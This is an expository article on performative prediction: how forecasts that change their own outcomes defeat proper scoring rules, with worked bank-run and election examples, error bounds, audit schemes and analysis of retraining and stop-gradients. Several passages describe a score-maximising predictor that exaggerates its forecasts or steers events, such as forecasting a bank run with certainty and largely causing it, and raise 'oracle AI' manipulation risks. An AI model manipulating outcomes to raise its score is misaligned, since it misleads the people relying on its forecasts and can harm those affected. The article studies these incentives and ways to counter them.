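# Training signals that depend on models' predictions of other models or of their own behaviour

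## Forecasts that change what they forecast

A training signal is a number computed from a model's output and used to adjust the model so that later outputs score higher. In some designs the output is a forecast about another model, or about the model itself. Developers who choose such a signal usually rely on a statistical guarantee that, with a well-chosen scoring rule, honest forecasts score best on average. The guarantee holds only if the forecast does not affect the outcome. Bank runs, wheat markets and election polls provided examples of forecasts that do affect the outcome long before anyone trained a language model, and the theory developed for those cases also applies to training signals.

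### Scores that reward honesty

A probabilistic forecast assigns a probability to each possible outcome, such as 70% to rain and 30% to a dry day. The *predictor*, a model or a person, reports the forecast and receives a score for it. The *principal* is whoever asks for the forecast and acts on it. The score depends on both the forecast and what then happens, so before the outcome is known, the predictor can calculate only an expected score, which is the average of the possible scores, each weighted by the probability of its outcome.

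Some scoring rules reward exaggeration. If the score is the probability that the forecast gave to whatever happened, a predictor that believes rain has a 70% chance expects a score of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 from reporting 70%, but 0.70 from reporting 100%. A *proper scoring rule* removes this incentive. S(p, q) denotes the expected score of report p when the outcome has probabilities q. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) defines a rule as proper if S(q, q) is at least as large as S(p, q) for every p and q. The rule is strictly proper if any report other than q has a lower expected score.

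Two strictly proper rules appear throughout the literature. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave the actual outcome. The quadratic score is twice that probability, minus the sum of the squares of all the probabilities in the forecast. The scores below use natural logarithms and are for a predictor who believes the chance of rain is 70%.

| Reported chance of rain | Log score if rain | Log score if dry | Expected log score | Quadratic score if rain | Quadratic score if dry | Expected quadratic score |
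|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.693 | −0.693 | −0.693 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 70% | −0.357 | −1.204 | −0.611 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.58 |
| 90% | −0.105 | −2.303 | −0.765 | 0.98 | −0.62 | 0.50 |

Honest reporting gives the highest expected score under both rules. With two outcomes, the expected quadratic score equals the score for honesty minus 2(p − q)², where p is now the reported chance of rain and q the believed one. Under the logarithmic rule, raising p adds to the expected score at the rate 0.7/p and subtracts from it at the rate 0.3/(1 − p), and these rates are equal only at p = 0.7. Both arguments assume that the believed chance of rain stays at 0.7 whatever the report is.

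### The reaction function

A *performative prediction* is one that changes the probability of what it predicts. To model this, Oesterheld and colleagues replace the fixed belief q with a *reaction function* f, which gives the true outcome probabilities f(p) once the predictor has made the forecast p. The function averages over anything else the predictor is unsure about, such as the weather or the news. They assume that the predictor knows f and the principal does not.

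Their example is a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a certain bank will suffer a run. Readers consult the forecast before deciding whether to withdraw their money. If p is the published probability of a run, the probability after publication is

f(p) = p − 3(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)/2.

The product is zero at 10%, 60% and 90%, so f(p) = p at those values. Such a forecast is a *fixed point*, meaning that it is still accurate after it is published. If the newspaper publishes 10%, most depositors stay calm and the chance of a run is 10%. If it publishes 90%, enough of them panic that the chance is 90%. Any other forecast is wrong once published. For example, a forecast of 30% leads to a 24.6% chance of a run, and a forecast of 70% leads to a 71.8% chance.

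Suppose the newspaper tries to correct its forecast by repeatedly publishing the probability that resulted from the last one. If it starts at 50%, the forecast falls to 47.6%, then 44.6%, and continues towards 10%. If it starts at 70%, the forecast rises to 71.8%, then 73.8%, and ends up near 90%. A forecast of 60% is as accurate as the ones near 10% and 90%, but it is unstable because f has a slope of about 1.2 there, so a small error grows with every correction.

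Oesterheld and colleagues count a forecast as honest if it is a fixed point, because the principal can draw no useful conclusion from a report p that may be far from f(p). By this standard, forecasts of 10% and 90% are equally honest, though the difference matters to the bank's customers. The forecast with the highest expected score also need not be a fixed point.

A forecast can also make itself wrong. *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026) takes the standard example from a 1963 article by the philosopher Buck. An agricultural economist predicts a glut of wheat and a sharp fall in its price, and the growers believe him and turn so much land to other uses that the glut never comes. To use invented numbers, suppose that publishing a forecast probability p of a glut makes the actual probability f(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p. A forecast of 80% then lowers the probability to 32%, a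 forecast of 20% results in 68%, and a forecast of 50% is accurate. The economist goes wrong by ignoring the growers' reaction, but one who knows f can still publish an accurate forecast.

Whether f slopes up or down depends on how people respond to each other. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) distinguishes "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, such as depositors in a bank run, from "hermits", who do the opposite, such as drivers avoiding a traffic jam. In the paper's model, when everyone is a tracker and believes the forecaster completely, a correct public forecast is possible even where a correct private one is not, because the announcement itself determines what people will do.

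### Can a public forecast be correct?

The modern discussion starts with *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* by the American sociologist Merton (1948), which defined the term as a false belief that prompts behaviour which makes the belief come true. His example was a parable set in 1932, in which a false rumour that the fictional Last National Bank is insolvent leads depositors to queue to withdraw their savings, and the bank fails within two days. Merton thought this pattern was peculiar to human affairs, since predictions of the return of Halley's comet do not affect its orbit. He named the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", in a footnote but did not discuss it further.

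Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, amends this definition in a way that suits the bank-run curve. He changes Merton's "false" to "false or arbitrary", because often nobody can say what the state of affairs was before anyone held a belief about it. He also asks whether a different belief would have produced a different outcome, which amounts to asking whether f is flat. This is hard to answer from observation, because each published forecast reveals only one point of the curve. Harel therefore prefers to compare a theory's forecasts over time. They came true before the growers believed the theory and failed afterwards. This comparison is easier to check, but it assumes that nothing else changed in between.

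Biggs adds a second requirement, that at least some of the people involved get cause and effect backwards. In his example, the depositors do not see that their own withdrawals cause the bank to fail. A predictor that knows f would not make this mistake, and could in principle choose a forecast because of the effects it would have.

Merton's essay raised the possibility that, if publication changes behaviour, no published forecast can be right. Two 1954 papers answered it, one by the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, the other by Herbert Simon, who dealt with the effect of polls on elections. Palacio-Vera restates Grunberg and Modigliani's version. Market equations determine a price that depends on what suppliers expect, and their expectations depend on the published forecast. The equations therefore reduce to a single reaction function from the forecast to the price, and a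 correct public forecast is a fixed point of that function.

Both papers relied on a theorem of the mathematician Brouwer. For a single quantity, the idea can be shown on a graph with the forecast on the horizontal axis, the result on the vertical axis, and a diagonal line where the two are equal. If the quantity has a lowest and a highest possible value, the curve starts on or above the diagonal, because no result can be below the lowest value, and ends on or below it, because no result can be above the highest. A curve without jumps must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere. Brouwer's theorem extends this to any number of quantities. It says that a continuous function from a closed, bounded and convex set into itself maps at least one point to itself. The probability forecasts over a finite list of outcomes form such a set, so continuity is the only condition left to check.

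Brouwer's theorem guarantees at least one fixed point, but there may be several, as in the bank-run example, which has three. Banach's theorem guarantees exactly one under a stronger condition. For any two forecasts, the gap between the resulting outcome probabilities must be at most a fixed fraction, less than one, of the gap between the forecasts. Repeated correction then converges to the fixed point from any starting forecast. The wheat example satisfies the condition with a factor of 0.6. Starting from 80%, corrections give 32%, 61%, 44% and 54%, and eventually settle at 50%. The bank-run curve violates the condition around 60%, where the outcome probabilities differ by more than the forecasts do.

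The 1954 result is more limited than it may seem. In the conclusion reproduced in Rochberg's *Some Comments on the Problem of Self-Affecting Predictions* (1967), Grunberg and Modigliani call boundedness and continuity "sufficient, though not necessary", and add that a correct public forecast is possible only if a correct private one is. Proving that a correct public forecast exists also does not show how to find it. Palacio-Vera points out that the forecaster has to know the whole reaction function, including how far people will believe the announcement.

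Critics have mostly attacked the assumption that the result varies continuously with the forecast. Harel collects their examples. In a town with ten voters, a candidate's share can take only eleven values, so no smooth curve connects forecast to result. Voters read polls as round numbers, and shoppers who would pay $39.99 balk at $40. The ten-voter objection loses its force when the forecast is a probability, because a candidate's chance of winning can take any value. Thresholds are harder to dismiss. Suppose a regulator closes a bank for the day whenever the published probability of a run is 50% or more. The true probability is 5% if the bank closes and 80% if it stays open. Every forecast below 50% is then too low and every forecast of 50% or more is too high, so there is no fixed point. Many readers with different thresholds would smooth out such a jump, but a single reader with a hard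 rule would not.

Harel's other objection is that people can invent new responses to a forecast. Suppose an astronomer announces that an asteroid will strike the Earth in a hundred days and that no existing technology can stop it, and an engineer then invents one that does. This case also counts against Merton's comet example, because a forecast from natural science changes the path of a body in space. Harel concludes that nobody can define the reaction function in such cases, because nobody can foresee a truly creative response. This objection seems right for a flat prediction of impact, but it is weaker for a probabilistic forecast, since the astronomer can assign some probability to a successful invention, even with little basis for the number. The economist Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, extended the 1954 question to a general model of exchange under uncertainty.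 He found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecast uses only a very narrow class of data.

### Three loops

In all these cases, people read a forecast and act on it. When the forecaster is a model, the forecast can also be connected to its outcome in two other ways, which raise different problems.

- **Someone reads the forecast and acts on it.** A navigation system names the fastest route out of a concert, and so many drivers take it that it jams, an example from Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*.
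- **The thing forecast is another model's output.** A model earns its score by guessing the grade that a second model will give an essay, and the second model sees the guess before it grades.
- **The thing forecast is the model's own conduct.** A model states the probability that it will refuse a certain request, and then receives the request.

The reaction function has a different source in each loop. For the navigation system, it comes from drivers' habits, which the developer can observe but hardly change. For the essay grader, it comes from a second model, whose inputs and training a developer may control, and which may itself be learning to predict the grader. The model that forecasts its own refusals produces both the forecast and the behaviour, so it can become more accurate either by forecasting better or by behaving more predictably.

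Public forecasts can combine these effects. In the lending example that Kehrenberg and colleagues discuss, a bank charges customers more interest when its model rates them as likely to default, and the higher interest makes them more likely to default. Some customers also learn which information the model uses and adjust their finances accordingly. School districts in the United States predict which pupils will not graduate so that they can spend money on helping them, and they want these forecasts to turn out wrong.

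### From score to behaviour

A score changes a model only through training. The models discussed here are formulas with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. For each training example, the training procedure computes the model's forecast and its score, then calculates how a small change in each parameter would alter the score. The list of these sensitivities is called the gradient. The procedure then shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that improves the score. Engineers usually speak of reducing a loss, which is the score with its sign reversed. Oesterheld and colleagues note that the cross-entropy loss used to train large language models is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed.

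Over many steps, training strengthens tendencies that raised the score, provided that the gradient registered the improvement. This doesn't require the model to want a high score or to know that one exists. In ordinary training the outcomes come from a dataset collected beforehand, so a change in the parameters can improve the score only by improving the forecast. But deploying a model alters the data. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a cycle in which developers train a model, release it, find that the world has shifted in response, and retrain on what they now observe. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining would leave it unchanged because it is already the best model for the data that its own release produces.

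## Why rewarding accuracy does not guarantee honest forecasts

Under a strictly proper rule, a forecast is performatively stable exactly when it is a fixed point, because a predictor that takes the outcome probabilities as given does best by reporting them. A predictor that accounts for its own influence instead compares the scores that forecasts would earn after people have reacted to them. A forecast p is *performatively optimal* if it maximises S(p, f(p)). Oesterheld and colleagues find that performatively optimal forecasts are usually not honest, in the sense of being fixed points, even when the scoring rule is strictly proper and the predictor knows exactly how people will react.

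### A worked example

Suppose a newspaper publishes the probability that a certain candidate will win an election, and some voters like to back a winner. The candidate's actual chance after publication is

f(p) = 0.7 + 0.3(p − 0.7).

Each percentage point added to the forecast adds 0.3 points to the candidate's chance. The only fixed point is 70%.

Under the quadratic rule, the expected score is the score for honesty minus 2(p − q)², where p is the forecast and q is the event's actual probability. The score for honesty is q² + (1 − q)², which equals 0.5 + 2(q − 0.5)². To find the best forecast, let x be the amount by which the forecast exceeds 0.7.

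1. The candidate's chance becomes 0.7 + 0.3x.
2. An honest forecast of that chance would score 0.5 + 2(0.2 + 0.3x)², which multiplies out to 0.58 + 0.24x + 0.18x².
3. The forecast misses the actual chance by x − 0.3x = 0.7x, so the penalty is 2(0.7x)² = 0.98x².
4. The expected score is therefore 0.58 + 0.24x − 0.80x².
5. Its slope, 0.24 − 1.6x, is zero at x = 0.15.

The forecast with the highest expected score is 85%. After the newspaper publishes it, the candidate has a 74.5% chance of winning, and the predictor's expected score is 0.598, compared with 0.580 for an honest forecast.

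| Forecast | Actual probability afterwards | Score for honesty at that probability | Penalty for the error | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 67.0% | 0.558 | 0.010 | 0.548 |
| 70% | 70.0% | 0.580 | 0 | 0.580 |
| 80% | 73.0% | 0.606 | 0.010 | 0.596 |
| 85% | 74.5% | 0.620 | 0.022 | 0.598 |
| 90% | 76.0% | 0.635 | 0.039 | 0.596 |
| 100% | 79.0% | 0.668 | 0.088 | 0.580 |

The penalty grows with the square of the error, so it is very small for a small exaggeration. Raising the forecast from 70% to 71% adds about 0.0024 to the score for honesty and incurs a penalty of about 0.0001. Even a forecast of 100%, which is off by 21 percentage points, scores the same as the honest forecast of 70%.

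### Why certainty raises the score

The third column of the table rises because the quadratic rule gives higher average scores for predictable events. An honest forecaster expects a score of 0.5 for an event with a 50% chance, 0.58 for one with a 70% chance, and 1 for a certainty. When nobody reacts to the forecast, this doesn't affect what the forecaster should report, because the forecast can't change how predictable the event is. When people do react, the forecaster can score higher by choosing a forecast that makes the event more predictable.

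Every strictly proper rule has this feature in some form. Let G(q) be the expected score of an honest forecast when the event has probability q. For a fixed report, the expected score is a straight line in q, because it is an average of two scores with weights q and 1 − q. Under a strictly proper rule, the curve G touches each of these lines where the report is honest and lies above it everywhere else. G is therefore strictly convex, meaning it bends upwards throughout. Oesterheld and colleagues rely on a 2007 theorem by the statisticians Gneiting and Raftery, which extends this result to any number of outcomes and proves the converse, that every strictly convex G gives a strictly proper rule.

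Giving honest forecasts the same expected score at every probability would not fix this, because G would then be flat rather than strictly convex. Strict convexity makes a forecaster report its beliefs when it cannot influence the outcome, but it also rewards the forecaster for changing the outcome when it can.

The best forecast can also be too low. Suppose publicity makes the leading candidate's supporters complacent, so that f(p) = 0.7 − 0.3(p − 0.7). The best forecast is then about 66%, below the honest 70%, and it raises the actual chance to about 71%. The distortion is smaller here because lowering the forecast raises the actual chance, so the gap between them widens and the penalty grows faster. In the wheat example, where f(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p, the quadratic rule does make the honest forecast optimal, because the fixed point is 50%, where G is at its lowest and a small change in the probability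 barely affects the score for honesty.

### How common the problem is

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no strictly proper scoring rule avoids these cases. For every such rule, and any fixed point that gives every outcome a nonzero probability, they construct a reaction function that has only that fixed point but under which another forecast scores higher. The function's slope is less than one, so a change in the forecast changes the outcome probabilities by a smaller amount.

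The construction starts from a world in which every forecast comes true exactly. Every forecast is then a fixed point, and because G is strictly convex, some other forecast scores higher than the chosen one. Weakening the forecast's influence very slightly pulls outcomes towards the chosen fixed point and makes it the only one, but scores change so little that the other forecast still does better. For example, let the fixed point be 50% and the slope 0.9. Under the quadratic rule, the honest forecast of 50% has an expected score of 0.5. A forecast of 100% makes the event 95% likely and has an expected score of 0.9.

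One could reply that such functions are rare. To see how often honesty is optimal, write g for the slope of G and g′ for the slope of g. The expected score of a forecast is G(p) + g(p)(f(p) − p), the height at f(p) of the line that touches G at p. Setting its derivative to zero gives the condition that any optimum strictly between 0% and 100% must satisfy:

p − f(p) = f′(p) × g(p)/g′(p).

The left side is the error. It is zero only if the right side is also zero, which requires either f′(p) = 0, meaning people stop reacting at exactly that forecast, or g(p) = 0, meaning G is at its lowest there. The wheat example meets the second condition because of the numbers chosen for it. Oesterheld and colleagues treat f as a smooth random curve whose height and slope at each point are not concentrated on particular values. They prove that, with probability one, no fixed point inside the range is optimal,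 and extend the result to any number of outcomes.

The theorem does not apply to forecasts that nobody reacts to. Their reaction function is flat, which the random curves almost never are, and honest forecasts remain optimal. The theorem also does not rule out forecasts of 0% or 100% that are both accurate and optimal, and it does not give the size of the errors. If people react only slightly, the optimal forecast is still dishonest under the condition above, but the error may be too small to matter.

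### How large the error can be

Let L be the largest slope of the reaction function, ignoring its sign. For two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues' bound on the error of an optimal forecast is

|p − f(p)| ≤ L × |g(p)|/g′(p).

The error is small if people react weakly to the forecast, or if G curves sharply relative to its slope. For the quadratic rule, g(p) = 4p − 2 and g′(p) = 4, so the bound is L × |p − 0.5|. In the election example this is 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.105, exactly the 10.5-point gap between the forecast of 85% and the actual 74.5%. A second bound, equal to the first divided by 1 − L, limits how far the optimal forecast can be from the fixed point. In the example this is 0.105/0.7 = 0.15, exactly the 15-point gap between the forecast of 85% and the fixed point of 70%.

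These bounds depend on the forecast. If the principal knows only L, the quadratic rule guarantees only that the error is at most L/2, or 15 points when L is 0.3. The error reaches 15 points when the fixed point is about 78.6%, because the best forecast is then 100% and the actual probability is 85%. The logarithmic rule has a smaller maximum error, about 0.22L. In the election example, its best forecast is about 79.5%, and the candidate then has about a 72.8% chance. Unlike the quadratic rule, it never makes a forecast of 0% or 100% optimal when the outcome remains uncertain, because the forecaster would risk an infinite loss.

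A principal who knew the slope could correct for the exaggeration. If the newspaper's editor knows that the slope is 0.3 and that the predictor maximises the quadratic score, the editor can use the condition for an optimum to convert a report of 85% back into a probability of 85 − 0.3 × 35 = 74.5%. But the model assumes that the principal does not know f, and the correction fails once the best report reaches 100%, because many different situations lead to that same report.

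The second bound becomes useless as L approaches one. Oesterheld and colleagues show this with a function whose only fixed point is 80% but for which almost every lower forecast is nearly self-fulfilling. With a slope of 0.97 below 80%, a forecast of 0% gives the event a 2.4% chance and earns an expected quadratic score of 0.952, compared with 0.68 at the fixed point. The predictor's best forecast is therefore 80 percentage points from the only fully honest one, but only 2.4 points from the event's resulting probability. A principal who mainly needs reliable numbers should worry more about inaccuracy than about distance from the fixed point.

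Oesterheld and colleagues ran simulations with five outcomes to see what happens in less carefully chosen cases. They generated 1,000 random linear reaction functions and searched for the forecast with the highest expected quadratic score under each. They stopped 52 searches that had not finished within two minutes, leaving 948 usable runs. They measured errors by Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between two lists of probabilities. For example, the distance is about 0.1 when one outcome's probability is seven percentage points too high and another's is seven too low.

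| Measured on 948 runs | Mean | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy: distance from the forecast to the actual probabilities | 0.100 | 0.042 | 0.076 | 0.138 |
| Distance from the forecast to the fixed point | 0.152 | 0.044 | 0.092 | 0.210 |

How strongly people reacted explained only part of the variation in inaccuracy (correlation 0.31). Inaccuracy correlated more strongly with the position of the fixed point (0.41), and errors tended to be larger when it was far from equal probabilities for all five outcomes. This fits the two-outcome case, in which the incentive to exaggerate is weakest near 50%. The bound based only on L was far too high, exceeding the actual inaccuracy by 0.404 on average.

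The averages come from simulations in which forecasts strongly influence what they predict. Oesterheld and colleagues' fitted line implies that the strongest effect of a change in the forecast was, on average, about 0.56 times the size of the change. Few published forecasts have that much influence, so the simulations are better evidence that sizeable errors can arise without specially constructed examples than of how large errors would be in practice.

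### Rules that keep the error small

The error bound suggests a way to design a better rule. If G bends sharply enough compared with its steepness, the optimal forecast must lie close to the truth. An exponential curve has the same ratio everywhere. If g(p) is e raised to the power Kp, then g(p)/g′(p) = 1/K, and the error is at most L/K. For two outcomes, a designer who knows a limit on L can therefore make the error as small as desired by choosing a large enough K. (The value of K printed in Oesterheld and colleagues' proof allows twice the intended error, which doubling K corrects.)

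In the election example, K = 30 keeps the error to one percentage point. The best forecast becomes 71.4%, and the candidate's actual chance is 70.4%.

The drawback of this rule is that the penalty for a small misreport varies enormously across the range of probabilities. The penalty is proportional to the curvature of G, which grows as e to the power Kp. With K = 30, the penalty for a given small misreport is about 150 times as large near 67% as near 50%, and about three million times as large near 75% as near 25%. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a person would need to be offered millions of dollars for accuracy in one part of the range and a few cents in another. A model trained on such a score might learn to forecast well near 67% and badly near 50%, since errors near 50% would hardly affect its training.

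They also prove that any proper rule that guarantees a small error for all reaction functions with a given L must have stakes that vary by a factor that grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks, even for probabilities between 25% and 75%. With L = 0.3 and a permitted error of one percentage point, the minimum factor is below one, so the theorem does not exclude any rule. With a permitted error of a tenth of a percentage point, the minimum factor is above 20,000. Rules much less extreme than the exponential one might therefore exist for modest accuracy, though the theorem does not provide them.

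With three outcomes, the repair fails, because for any given L there is some level of error that no proper rule can rule out. Oesterheld and colleagues' proof treats the possible forecasts as points in a triangle and G as the height of a surface above it. A contour line on this surface joins forecasts that would get the same expected score if they were honest. Suppose a misreport along a contour makes people react in a way that moves the actual probabilities uphill, where an honest forecast would score higher. With two outcomes, misreports can only move along a single line, and the designer can make the penalty for errors along it as large as necessary. With three, the penalty for a misreport along the contour depends on how sharply the contour bends. A contour that encloses a sizeable part of the triangle must have stretches that bend only gently, where the gain from moving uphill exceeds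 the penalty.

The proof establishes a small unavoidable error, about 1.3% of L when L is small. For L = 0.3, the construction gives a Euclidean distance of about 0.0035, less than half a percentage point. The result rules out a guarantee of perfect accuracy in the limit, but it does not show that every rule for three outcomes must perform badly. The unsolved practical problem is to find a rule for many outcomes that keeps both errors and stakes tolerable.

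### Adding audits

A principal can also punish misreporting directly. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) models an expert who risks an audit, such as a financial institution whose documents a court can demand. Let b be the event's probability without the forecast's influence. In Chan's "drift" model, publishing a forecast p moves the probability from b part of the way towards p, to f(p) = αp + (1 − α)b. The election example has α = 0.3 and b = 0.7. The expected audit penalty is (k/2)(p − b)², where k measures how strict the audits are.

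For the quadratic rule, provided that k is greater than 4α − 2, Chan finds that the best forecast is

b + α(2b − 1)/(k + 2 − 4α),

or 0% or 100% if the formula gives a value outside that range. With no audits, k is zero and the formula gives 85%, as in the derivation above. With k = 0.4 the best forecast is 80%, with k = 1.6 it is 75%, and with k = 11.2 it is 71%. It never reaches 70%. Chan proves this for every strictly proper rule that treats the two outcomes alike, and for every finite cost of failing an audit, except when b is 0%, 50% or 100%. The reason is that the audit cost, like the penalty for inaccuracy, is flat at the honest forecast. A tiny exaggeration risks almost nothing and gains something.

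Chan's solution is to stop rewarding accuracy. If the expert receives the same payment whatever happens, G is flat and the expert gains nothing by influencing the event. A constant payment alone gives no reason to be honest, but the audits now do, because the expert's expected income is highest when the audit cost is zero, which happens only when p = b. A human expert would in effect receive a salary and risk punishment for lying.

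Chan acknowledges that it is unclear how to impose an audit cost on an algorithm. The model also assumes that larger misreports are more likely to be caught, so the auditor must know something about b. That may be difficult, because a misreport may look as plausible as an honest forecast. If the auditor can find b only by making an equally good forecast, the expert is unnecessary. The scheme makes more sense if the auditor can examine what the expert believed, for instance from internal records. A fixed payment also gives the expert no incentive to learn about the event.

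Reporting b honestly does not always produce an accurate forecast after publication. It does in the drift model, where b is a fixed point. Chan's other model, "reversion", describes events that become less certain when the forecast is extreme, as when supporters of a candidate who looks sure to win stay at home. The actual probability is a weighted average of 50% and b, with a weight of 4(p − 0.5)² on 50%, where p is the published forecast. If b is 80% and the expert publishes 80%, the actual chance falls to 69.2%. The fixed point is about 73.4%. An audit that holds the expert to b therefore requires a forecast that publication makes wrong by almost 11 points. Chan's numerical results for this model show underforecasting when b is above 50%, the reverse of the drift model, so a principal who does not know which model applies would not know whether to correct a report upward or downward.

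### Whether a fixed point is honest enough

If a scoring rule did make predictors report fixed points, the principal would receive accurate numbers. But in cases like the bank run, the predictor could still choose whether to report 10%, 60% or 90%.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under any strictly proper rule, a fixed point that lies between others has a lower expected score than at least one of them, so the 60% forecast never has the highest expected score. Under the quadratic rule, its expected score is 0.52, while 10% and 90% both have an expected score of 0.82. These two forecasts score the same because their outcomes are equally predictable, even though the bank is much more likely to fail in the 90% case.

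The tie disappears once the predictor may choose any forecast. A forecast of 100% makes a run 94.6% likely and has an expected quadratic score of 0.892, the highest possible in this example. The best low forecast is about 3%, which leads to an 8.2% chance of a run and a score of about 0.844. A predictor that maximised the quadratic score would therefore forecast a bank run with certainty and largely cause it, although an accurate forecast of 10% was available. The score does not take the depositors into account, and the high forecast scores higher only because, with this particular curve, it makes the outcome slightly more predictable.

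A rule that treats the two outcomes differently would also break the tie. Under the exponential rule above, an honest forecast scores higher when the outcome the designer puts in the formula is more probable. An honest forecast of a 90% chance of a run therefore scores higher than one of 10% if that outcome is a run, and lower if it is the absence of a run. A designer who knew which outcome was better could use this, but the predictor would then have a strong incentive to bring about that outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues warn that this incentive may be undesirable even where it is compatible with honesty.

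An inaccurate forecast can also be better for the world than an accurate one. Suppose the event in the example with a slope of 0.97 is a bank run. At the only fixed point, the chance of a run is 80%, while the misleading forecast of 0% reduces it to 2.4%. Publishing a fixed point may therefore be unwise, even though the principal can rely on it.

For this reason Oesterheld and colleagues say that an ideal predictor would not consider how to influence the world. They are concerned with "oracle AI", a proposed kind of system that only answers questions and that some researchers regard as safer than a system that pursues goals. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* argues that an oracle's attempts to make the world more predictable can be very dangerous even if they do not end in a fixed point. The election example is a mild case, in which the predictor changes the candidate's chances without ever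 making its forecast come true.

When there is only one fixed point, an honest predictor cannot steer events by choosing between forecasts. A forecast that the sun will rise, for example, is not a self-fulfilling prophecy, because no other forecast would have come true instead. Oesterheld and colleagues consider this case more manageable, and suggest using a model that reports fixed points only where there is a unique and desirable one. But they also show that a score-maximising predictor may not report a fixed point even when it is unique. The election has only one, yet a forecast of 85%, which is not the fixed point, still scores best. Their suggestion therefore works only for a predictor that treats the outcome probabilities as given when it chooses its forecast, and some training procedures do lead to such forecasts.

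## Whether training makes a model use its influence

A predictor can optimise its forecast while accounting for the forecast's effect on the outcome, which leads to the performatively optimal forecast. It can also treat the outcome probabilities as fixed, choose the forecast that fits them best, and repeat this when they change. In the election example, where a forecast p gives the candidate a chance of f(p) = 0.7 + 0.3(p − 0.7), joint optimisation leads to a forecast of 85% and repeated fitting leads to 70%. The way the training procedure calculates its corrections largely determines which method a model learns.

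### Repeated retraining

Perdomo and colleagues introduced performative stability in *Performative Prediction* (2020), which started the field of the same name. A forecast p* is stable if S(p, f(p*)) is highest at p = p*, where f(p*) is the outcome probabilities that result from forecasting p*, and S is the expected score of forecast p under those probabilities. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points of f.

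Perdomo and colleagues also studied the cycle of release and retraining as a way to find stable models, and called it *repeated risk minimisation*. Each round, the developer completely refits the model to the latest data. For a single forecast under a strictly proper rule, this means replacing p with f(p), the same correction as in the bank-run example. Suppose the newspaper starts from 85%, the forecast with the highest expected quadratic score, and makes this correction after each election in a series where voters always react the same way.

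| Round | Published forecast | Actual probability afterwards | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.0% | 74.5% | 0.598 |
| 1 | 74.5% | 71.4% | 0.589 |
| 2 | 71.4% | 70.4% | 0.583 |
| 3 | 70.4% | 70.1% | 0.581 |

Each round closes 70% of the remaining distance to the fixed point, because f has a slope of 0.3. The expected score falls every time, even though each new forecast is the best one for the probability the newspaper has just observed. If the candidate's chance had stayed at 74.5%, changing the forecast from 85% to 74.5% would have raised the expected score from 0.598 to 0.620. But the new forecast also makes the election less predictable, which lowers the expected score by more than the extra accuracy raises it.

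Kehrenberg and colleagues restate Perdomo and colleagues' general condition for convergence. In it, ε is the largest change in the data per unit of change in the model's parameters, γ is the smallest curvature of the loss, and β is the largest rate at which the gradient of the loss changes with the parameters or the data. If ε is less than γ/β, retraining converges to a unique stable model, and each round multiplies the distance from that model by at most εβ/γ. In the election example, the forecast is the only parameter. The quadratic rule has γ = β = 4, and ε is the slope of 0.3, so εβ/γ is 0.3, the same as the rate in the table.

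People may react gradually. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a variant in which a fixed share of the environment stays as it was in each round while the rest responds to the latest model. If half the voters respond each time, the forecast still approaches 70%, but each round removes 35% of the remaining distance instead of 70%.

The guarantee is harder to apply to large models. A neural network's loss does not curve upwards everywhere as a function of its parameters, so the known proofs establish only that training approaches a state where the gradient is small. Kehrenberg and colleagues point to later work by Mofakhami and colleagues, which instead requires the loss to curve upwards as a function of the model's outputs, a much easier condition to satisfy. Real-world tests are rare because every round requires releasing a model and waiting for the world to respond. A bank's customers, for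 example, may take years to change their finances. Most experiments therefore add an artificial reaction to an existing dataset. They show that the algorithms work when the reaction has the assumed form, but provide little evidence about how people react.

Kehrenberg and colleagues treat stability mainly as a substitute for optimality, because an institution that deploys a model usually wants the lowest possible loss. They note that retraining can end far from the optimum even for simple reactions. A principal who wants accurate forecasts has the opposite preference, and benefits when retraining fails to find 85%.

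### Stop-gradients

Developers of large models usually adjust the parameters in small steps instead of refitting them completely. To see where such steps lead, let G(p) again be the expected score of an honest forecast, g its slope, and g′ the slope of g. The expected score of a published forecast then changes with p at the rate

g′(p) × (f(p) − p) + g(p) × f′(p).

The first product is an accuracy term, which pulls the forecast towards the actual probability. The second is an influence term, which rewards the forecast for moving that probability to where honest forecasts score higher. Under the quadratic rule, the election example gives these values:

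| Forecast | Accuracy term | Influence term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | +0.28 | +0.12 | +0.40 |
| 70% | 0 | +0.24 | +0.24 |
| 80% | −0.28 | +0.36 | +0.08 |
| 85% | −0.42 | +0.42 | 0 |
| 90% | −0.56 | +0.48 | −0.08 |

A training procedure that follows the sum stops at 85%, and one that follows only the accuracy term stops at 70%. In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson show that ordinary gradient training on observed outcomes follows only the accuracy term, on average. Suppose the newspaper publishes 70%, waits for the result, and calculates how a slightly different forecast would have scored. If the candidate won, the gradient of the quadratic score is 4 × 0.3 = 1.2, so training raises the forecast. If the candidate lost, the gradient is −4 × 0.7 = −2.8, so training lowers it. A win has a probability of 70% and a loss 30%, so the adjustments cancel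 on average (0.7 × 1.2 = 0.3 × 2.8). The influence term is missing because the calculation uses the recorded election result and doesn't include the possibility that a different forecast would have changed it.

A *stop-gradient* is a point in the training computation through which no learning signal passes. Programmers can insert one deliberately with a function from a machine-learning library. Here one arises automatically, because the procedure differentiates the score of an observed outcome rather than the average score over the outcomes that the forecast makes likely.

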